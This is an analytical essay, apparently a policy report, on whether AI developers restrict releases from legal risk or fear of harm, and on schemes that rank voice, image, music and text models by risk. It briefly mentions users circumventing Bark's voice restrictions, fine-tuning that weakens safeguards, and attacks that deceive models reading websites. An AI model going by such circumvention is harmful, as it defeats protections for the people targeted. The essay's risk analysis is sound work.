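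The letters were worrying partly because of Midler's case against Ford, which also involved a star who had turned down a job and a substitute who sounded like her. OpenAI said it had chosen Sky's actress before contacting Johansson, which would make the two cases less alike. OpenAI was also receiving much bad publicity, and a company might drop one of several voices for that reason alone. The decision shows that OpenAI responded to a famous person's complaint, but not whether it feared a lawsuit or bad publicity more.

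### Models held back with little copyright risk

Copyright has little to do with why OpenAI and Anthropic held back GPT-2, Voice Engine and Mythos. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, no major copyright case had challenged the training of a language model. Releasing the smallest version first would not have protected OpenAI from such a case, because OpenAI trained every version on the same web pages. Starting with the smallest makes sense only if OpenAI feared what the larger versions could do.

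OpenAI also had little to fear from copyright owners over Voice Engine's preset voices, because it had hired the actors who recorded them. Claims over likeness were a more realistic risk. OpenAI explained in March 2024 why it was withholding the cloning feature, eight days after Tennessee's governor signed the ELVIS Act, but it had already been selling only preset voices since the previous November. It also urged banks to stop using voices as proof of identity, which would not protect it from a celebrity's lawsuit.

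Suno drew a similar distinction between voice cloning and music in 2023. It released Bark, a downloadable speech model, but limited users to voices it supplied, citing the risk of misuse. Users soon found ways around the limit. That same year, Suno launched a music service trained on the record companies' songs. Suno was willing to risk a copyright fight over music but still restricted voice cloning, which is good evidence that copyright does not explain caution about voices.

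Of the release decisions considered here, legal exposure explains the one on Mythos least well. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of concerns about hacking, but it continued to sell Claude models to the public while facing copyright claims over them. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Anthropic's framework had no threshold for hacking, and the law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, are small compared with what Anthropic could earn from a leading model. Anthropic might have feared liability for a serious cyberattack, but it would be difficult to prove that a particular model caused one.

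### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | Copyright or likeness risk | When the developer acted | More likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 released in stages, 2019 | Low | Before full release | Fear of harm |
| Stability AI's permitted music and scraped images, 2022 | High for music, less clear for images | Before release | Legal risk, perhaps with ethics |
| Voice Engine's cloning withheld, 2023–24 | Moderate, over likeness | Before wide release | Fear of harm |
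| Sky paused, 2024 | High for one voice | After lawyers' letters | Legal risk or reputation |
| Sora 2's character rules changed, 2025 | High | Days after release | Legal risk |
| Udio's downloads stopped, 2025 | High | On settling a suit | Legal risk |
| Mythos Preview limited, 2026 | Low | Before general release | Fear of harm |
| Suno's older models retired, 2026 | High | After settling a suit | Legal risk |

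These well-documented cases are not a random sample, so counting them would not show which motive is more common. Their timing is more informative, because developers who feared harm usually acted before release, while legal risk mostly led developers to change products that were already available. Stability AI's caution about music is the main exception.

Developers may treat the two risks differently because they can settle a copyright suit after launch, often by paying for a licence, but they cannot recall a fake video or malicious code once it has spread. The difference in treatment may also be smaller than it looks. Legal exposure may prevent more releases than outsiders can see, because settlements leave a public record while a lawyer's advice to cancel a product normally stays confidential.

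Competition can discourage or encourage caution. A developer that waits may lose customers to a rival, as Google risked doing with image models. But once a company has paid for licences, it benefits if its rivals have to pay as well. Some of the music companies that Water & Music interviewed wanted exclusive training data for commercial reasons, so a careful choice of data may partly be an attempt to keep competitors out.

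Cost and quality also explain some restrictions that look like caution. A company can save money by serving one generation of models instead of several, so Suno might eventually have retired its older models even without a lawsuit. A developer may also keep a feature private because it does not work well enough, and present the delay as responsible. These explanations are weaker for restrictions that reduce sales of a working product, such as OpenAI's decision not to let customers clone voices.

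### When legal risk follows harm

Legal risk and harm often give developers reason to make the same decision. In October 2025, Character.AI said it would stop letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Families had sued it after teenagers died, and regulators were asking questions. The lawsuits gave the company a legal reason to act, but they arose from the harm. In such cases, it makes little sense to ask whether a developer responded to the legal risk or to the harm.

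Legal risk and concern about harm can still call for different restrictions where the law varies by place but the danger does not. In two such cases, X and xAI varied their restrictions with the law. X blocked some of Grok's sexualized images only in places where they were illegal, although the images could humiliate people anywhere. xAI withholds voice cloning in Illinois, where people can sue under the state's voiceprint law, but offers it in Texas, where only the attorney general can enforce a similar law. Illinois also requires written consent, which may partly explain the difference.

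Copyright law also addresses a real harm, since generated songs can reduce musicians' income. The settlements address it imperfectly. Constantin pointed out that the labels would receive money as soon as v6 launched, while artists would have to wait for a product that Suno had not yet built. Background composers who lose commissions may receive nothing if their work is not in a partner's catalogue.

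Some victims have much less power than others to make developers careful. A family that loses $10,000 to a cloned voice can usually recover no more than that in court, while a record company can seek far more for a single song without proving any loss. A developer trying only to minimize its legal costs would therefore spend more on checking songs for copied melodies than on checking whether speakers had consented to the use of their voices.

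## Schemes for ranking modalities by risk

A developer that wants to base its caution on harm rather than lawsuits needs a way to compare a voice cloner with a photo editor or a chatbot before it releases any of them. Several public bodies and one industry coalition have published schemes that sort models by type. Most were designed for another purpose, but each could be the basis for a ranking.

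### Partnership on AI's three classes

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, comes closest to ranking modalities by risk. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sorts models into three classes and recommends more precautions for the higher ones.

| Class | What puts a model there | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialized | A narrow task with less potential for harm | Music generators |
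| Advanced | Output that people struggle to tell from reality, possible use in impersonation or attacks, or several modalities | Text-to-speech, voice impersonation, image and video generators, code generators, chatbots |
| Frontier | Abilities or computing power well beyond existing models, or the power to act in the real world | Extremely large multimodal models |

Partnership on AI asks developers who publish the weights of a specialized model to test the model internally and document its limits. For an advanced model, it also asks for outside evaluation, tests that try to make the model misbehave, a system for reporting incidents, and a policy for ending support.

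Music is the only example in the lowest class, although many companies are especially careful with it because they fear lawsuits. None of the questions that decide a model's class concerns copyright or musicians' income.

The placement of music looks doubtful even by Partnership on AI's own criteria. A model belongs in the middle class if people have difficulty telling its output from reality, even if it does only one thing. Most people in Deezer's survey could not tell generated songs from a human one, so a generator with convincing singing would seem to qualify. Partnership on AI also tells developers to choose the higher class when a model does not fit neatly. That rule puts Suno with the voice cloners, though an instrumental model such as MusicGen might stay in its current class.

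The middle category includes both a speech generator with one fixed voice and a tool that can imitate anyone, so it is too broad to help much with the choices developers find hardest. Partnership on AI partly makes up for this by varying its advice by type of release. For example, it gives different instructions to developers who offer a voice cloner for download than to those who keep it on their own servers.

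### Germany's list of risks

*Generative AI Models*, published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), marks each risk with the kinds of model it applies to. The first edition (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023) covered language models, and the January 2025 edition added image and video generators. It lists 28 risks, divided as follows.

| Kind of risk | Text | Image | Video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
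| Ordinary use | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Misuse | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Attacks on the model | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 21 |

The marks show whether a risk is relevant to a modality, not how likely or severe it is, so they don't establish that text is about a third more dangerous than video. The totals also depend on how BSI divided the risks. Malicious software accounts for three entries: writing it, planting it where programmers will pick it up, and getting an application to run it. A single entry for fake content covers invented product reviews, propaganda, blackmail pictures and pornography. If BSI had divided fake content as finely as malicious software, the totals for images and video would be closer to the total for text.

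This emphasis suits the intended readers, companies and public authorities deciding whether to use generative AI. They need to know how a model could compromise their computers. The harm to a woman whose face appears in a fake nude is far worse, but it does not threaten these organizations' networks.

Of the six risks that apply only to text, four concern program code, and the other two involve deceiving a model that reads messages, websites or documents. This supports the view that text models are distinctive mainly because they can operate computers.

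The list leaves out sound. Alt and colleagues considered only the pictures in generated video because most video generators did not yet produce a soundtrack, though the leading ones now do. BSI has named audio generators as a possible later addition.

### The European Commission's language test

The European Commission has made the clearest official argument for treating modalities differently. The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models extra duties, such as documenting the model and adopting a copyright policy. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text.

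The Commission's reason is that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives it such a wide range of abilities. It counts speech as language, but it exempts models that do only one narrow task, such as reading text aloud, making songs or making sound effects, even if their training compute was ten times the threshold.

The Commission therefore starts with modality, then corrects the result based on what the model can do. But its test measures breadth of ability, which is a poor guide to some harms, such as voice-cloning scams, where a model only needs to do one thing well.

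Model size can be an equally misleading guide to risk. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people used to make sexual images of children, has only 860 million parameters, according to *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. The report was officially about far larger models, so the agency had to extrapolate from smaller ones to discuss the harms of image generation.

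### Comparing a release with existing tools

None of these schemes measures how much harm a particular release would add. The six steps that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for estimating marginal risk are meant to do that. For a voice cloner, a developer might work through them like this:

1. **Threat:** a stranger finds a recording of someone online, imitates them on the phone and asks a relative for money.
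2. **Existing harm:** Americans reported losing almost $3 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2024.
3. **Existing defences:** the relative can hang up and call back, and a bank can question an unusual transfer.
4. **Added harm:** listeners usually accept a clone as the person it copies, but researchers have not compared how many people pay when the caller uses one and when the caller does not.
5. **New defences:** most audio detectors do not work during a live call, though a family can agree on a password.
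6. **Assumptions:** the scammer cannot easily get an equally good cloner elsewhere.

The analysis fails at the fourth step for lack of evidence, and the sixth step is probably false now that anyone can download a cloner. Going through the steps is still worthwhile because the developer learns which experiment to run.

Stating assumptions also helps readers see when a risk assessment no longer holds. Kapoor and colleagues found that automated searches for software flaws posed a low risk, provided that defenders kept better access to the best tools. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders early access to their new models, in effect trying to keep that assumption true.

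The framework is not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not compare benefits with risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The NTIA also considered marginal risk but warned that precise estimates are "challenging to produce", because image and video generators are new and reports of social harm are unreliable. It still found that open models increased the risk of sexual images of adults and children, compared with both closed models and older tools. It doubted that open models added much to the risk of political deepfakes, since people could already make those with closed models. One image generator can produce both kinds of content, so the NTIA's findings rank harms more than modalities.

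*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may later fine-tune the model and weaken its safeguards.

Even a good comparison with existing models can make a release look safer than it is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical biology knowledge that OpenAI ran before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so publishing it seemed to add little risk. But the best models in the test scored within five points of the estimated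 level of human experts, which made the existing models themselves a reason for concern.

Bengio compares this problem to the story of the frog in slowly heating water. If each of 15 successive releases raises the total harm by 5%, every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but the total more than doubles. Bengio proposes deciding first how much total risk is tolerable, then comparing each addition with that limit.

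### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much a ranking depends on existing tools:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × loss per success

The table applies it to three products, using invented figures. For the voice cloner, "attempts" means attempts at a scam in which the scammer poses as a relative in trouble; for the photo editor, attempts to undress someone in a photograph; and for the music generator, tracks that fraudsters upload to collect royalties.

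| Product | Attempts a year | Success without it | Success with it | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice cloner | 100,000 | 1% | 3% | $10,000 | $20 million |
| Photo editor | 200,000 | 50% | 60% | $500 | $10 million |
| Music generator | 1,000,000 | 40% | 50% | $20 | $2 million |

Here the voice cloner is the most dangerous release and the music generator the least. Suppose scammers can already download a cloner that is almost as good, so that 2.9% of their attempts succeed without the new one. The new cloner's output sounds the same as before, but it now causes only 100 extra frauds instead of 2,000. Its added harm falls from $20 million to $1 million, which moves it from first place to last.

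Once the new cloner is out, 3,000 people a year lose a total of $30 million in both cases, so the public is no safer in the second. The cases differ in how much of that loss the developer could have prevented by withholding its product. A regulator deciding which crimes to fight should consider the full $30 million, but a developer deciding whether to release should consider how much its product adds to the loss.

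The formula also assumes that a release does not change the number of attempts. But Solaiman and colleagues point out that an easy interface lets people with few technical skills misuse a model, as with apps that put a simple interface on an image generator to make fake nudes. Suppose the new cloner is only slightly better than the old one but so much easier to use that attempts double to 200,000. Successful frauds would then rise from 2,900 to 6,000, adding $31 million in harm. The cloner would rank first again, by a wider margin than before.

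### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The number of attempts is mostly a guess. Fraud records rarely show whether a caller used a cloned voice. Photo editing has a better count from one unusual case, in which Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, nine times the table's figure for a whole year. For music, Deezer counts generated tracks and fraudulent streams, but not how many of those tracks were uploaded to commit fraud.

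Experiments provide partial evidence about success rates with a model. They measure how often listeners accept a clone as the person it copies, but the formula requires the share of those listeners who would send money.

The success rate without the model is even harder to estimate, because it requires a comparison group that uses only the tools already available. Meta found that listeners rated Voicebox's imitations closer to the original voice than those of an older cloner. A study that also measured how often each tool deceived people who knew the speaker would help fill this gap.

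Some evidence about the financial loss per success comes from the FBI's figures for 2025, which work out at about $40,000 for each complaint that mentioned AI. That average combines every modality, and a few enormous losses probably raise it well above the typical loss. People who lose small amounts may also be less likely to complain.

The formula leaves out disruption. When a composer loses a commission to generated music, no one has made an attempt against the composer that could succeed or fail. This omission biases the comparison in favour of the music generator, whose main harm to society may be lost work rather than fraud.

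### Why fraud and sexual abuse resist one scale

The least defensible number in the table is the $500 loss assigned to each fake nude. No experiment can determine this figure, and the ranking depends on it. At $1,000, the photo editor would tie with the voice cloner, and above that it would rank first.

A bank can return stolen money, but nobody can make classmates forget a picture or be sure that every copy is gone. The same kind of image may embarrass one victim briefly and drive another out of school, so an average would hide the worst cases, which are a large part of the reason for caution. Most people would reject the calculation itself for sexual images of children, because they do not think any amount of saved money could make up for the abuse.

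NIST, the US standards agency, published a *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) as a companion to its earlier framework for managing AI risks. The profile defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but does not measure every consequence in the same unit. It lists 12 risks, sorted mainly by outcome, such as help with weapons, loss of privacy, and abusive imagery.

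A developer can do the same and keep financial harm and sexual abuse in separate columns. It can still rank two products when one is at least as bad in every column and worse in one. In the first version of the example, the voice cloner is worse than the music generator, because it adds more fraud and neither product makes sexual images. The developer can't rank the cloner and the photo editor this way, so it would have to set a separate limit on each kind of harm.

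### The case for ranking by modality

The main advantage of modality is that anyone can observe it. A developer knows from the start of a project whether its model will produce speech, and a regulator can check without testing it. This also makes modality hard to manipulate, because a company can't redefine a video generator as a text model in the way that Anthropic could rewrite its definition of a dangerous level of biological skill.

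Ranking by modality also matches how the available defences are divided. Detectors usually work on one kind of output, and one that is excellent on still images of faces may be useless on video. Laws make similar distinctions. The EU, for example, requires less disclosure for most generated text than for deepfake images, audio and video.

Harms also cluster by modality. In the news reports that Marchal and colleagues collected, most impersonations used audio or video, and nearly all the sexual material was images or video. So a developer that knew only its product's modality could make a good guess about which misuse to test for first.

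### The case against

A single model now often produces several modalities. Alt and colleagues recommend considering at least the risks of every modality a model can produce, and Partnership on AI treats the combination itself as a reason to put a model in its middle class. Both rules are sensible, but they rank most leading models the same. As developers merge their products, a ranking of modalities will distinguish between fewer models.

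Risk also varies more within a modality than between modalities. OpenAI's Voice Engine, for example, produced both the preset voices that the company sold and the cloned voices that it withheld. A scammer can use a preset voice for a hoax call to a school, but not to pass as a particular person's grandson. In the worked example, a product with only preset voices would leave the scammer's success rate close to the original 1%.

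Images vary just as much in risk. The same image editor can make an invented landscape and an edited photograph of a real person. The landscape can mislead people, for instance if someone presents it as a photograph of a flood, but only the edited photograph can humiliate someone.

Text is an even broader category, since it includes genetic and protein sequences written as strings of letters. Some specialized biological design tools produce such sequences. NIST notes that specialized biological design tools may help with dangerous designs in ways that ordinary language models cannot.

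Modality is therefore useful for deciding what to test, but it cannot tell a developer how cautious to be once the results are in.

### Ranking by function

A developer could instead assess a product's risk by what it lets people do. Five functions account for most of the misuse and danger that have led companies to restrict a model.

| Function | How it can cause harm | Usual modalities | A safeguard that fits |
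| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating a named person | Exploits other people's trust in that person, or the person's reputation | Speech, music, video | Proof of the person's consent |
| Altering photos of real people | Humiliates them or fabricates evidence against them | Image, video | Refusal of sexual and deceptive edits |
| Live conversation | Adapts to the victim and can run thousands of deceptions at once | Text, speech | Limits on each account, and notice that the speaker is a machine |
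| Expert technical help | Lets people attempt harm beyond their own skill | Mostly text | Filters, with exceptions for approved experts |
| Acting on computers | Causes damage without any further human step | Text, as code or commands | Restricted permissions and monitoring |

These functions have no single ranking by risk. Expert help and action on computers could harm a great many people at once, but such disasters are rare. Imitations and altered photographs usually harm fewer people at a time, but do so every day. Live conversation is dangerous mainly when combined with another function, as when a cloned voice can answer a suspicious relative's questions.

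The developer then needs to ask whether it could withdraw the function after release, which is possible on a hosted service but not once people have downloaded the weights. The answers to the two questions give four levels of caution.

| | Developer can withdraw access | Developer cannot withdraw access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the five functions | **Lowest:** ordinary release | **Second:** first test whether users could easily add one of the functions |
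| At least one of them | **Third:** staged release, a safeguard for each function, and a set level of misuse at which to stop | **Highest:** publish only if tests show little added harm and the total is tolerable |

Almost every chatbot holds live conversations and offers some technical help, so this table could become as crowded as Partnership on AI's middle category. Counting a function only above a certain level of capability would address this. Explaining how a vaccine works, for example, should not count as expert help with weapons, and developers try to draw that line with capability thresholds. But these levels take work to measure, and developers could define them in self-serving ways. Ranking by modality mostly avoids both problems.

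Functions can also change after release. Suno restricted its speech model Bark to preset voices, but users found ways around the limit. Partnership on AI advises developers to repeat their safety reviews when a model gains a new modality. Developers who judged products by function would also repeat them when a model gains a new function within the same modality, as when OpenAI let customers use copied voices with a model that already spoke in real time.

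### Testing the ranking on three releases

Applying the ranking to past releases makes it look better than it would have at the time, because we already know what went wrong. A fairer test uses only facts the developer knew on the day of release.

**Grok's photo editor (December 2025).** The feature altered photographs of real people on a hosted service, which puts it at the third level. That level would have required X and xAI to release it in stages, refuse sexual edits and choose in advance a rate of misuse at which to stop. Instead, they released it to X's users all at once and tightened the rules afterwards. If they had sampled the outputs and set the limit at even 10%, Grok would have exceeded it within days. Partnership on AI's scheme would have put Grok in the same class as DALL-E 2, but the testing it recommends for that class would probably have revealed the problem.

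VibeVoice-TTS, which Microsoft released in August 2025, could imitate anyone from a recording, and people could download it, so it belongs at the highest level. Releasing it might still have been reasonable, since a comparison with the voice cloners already available might have shown that it added little. But Microsoft would have had to make that comparison, and decide how much misuse it would accept, before publication, when the answer could still affect its decision. The ranking also separates this model from the VibeVoice speech model that Microsoft released that December with voices it had chosen itself, even though the two have the same modality.

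**Suno v6 (September 2026)** is a music generator that Suno hosts, with checks on uploads for unauthorized recordings. If those checks also prevent imitations of named singers, v6 has none of the five functions and belongs at the lowest level, where Partnership on AI also puts music. That level seems right for fraud and abuse, but it doesn't account for musicians who may lose work. Adding "doing work that people now sell" as a sixth function would not help much with the ranking, because chatbots, image generators and speech models do such work too, and the studies of freelancers that covered both writing and pictures found losses of similar size.
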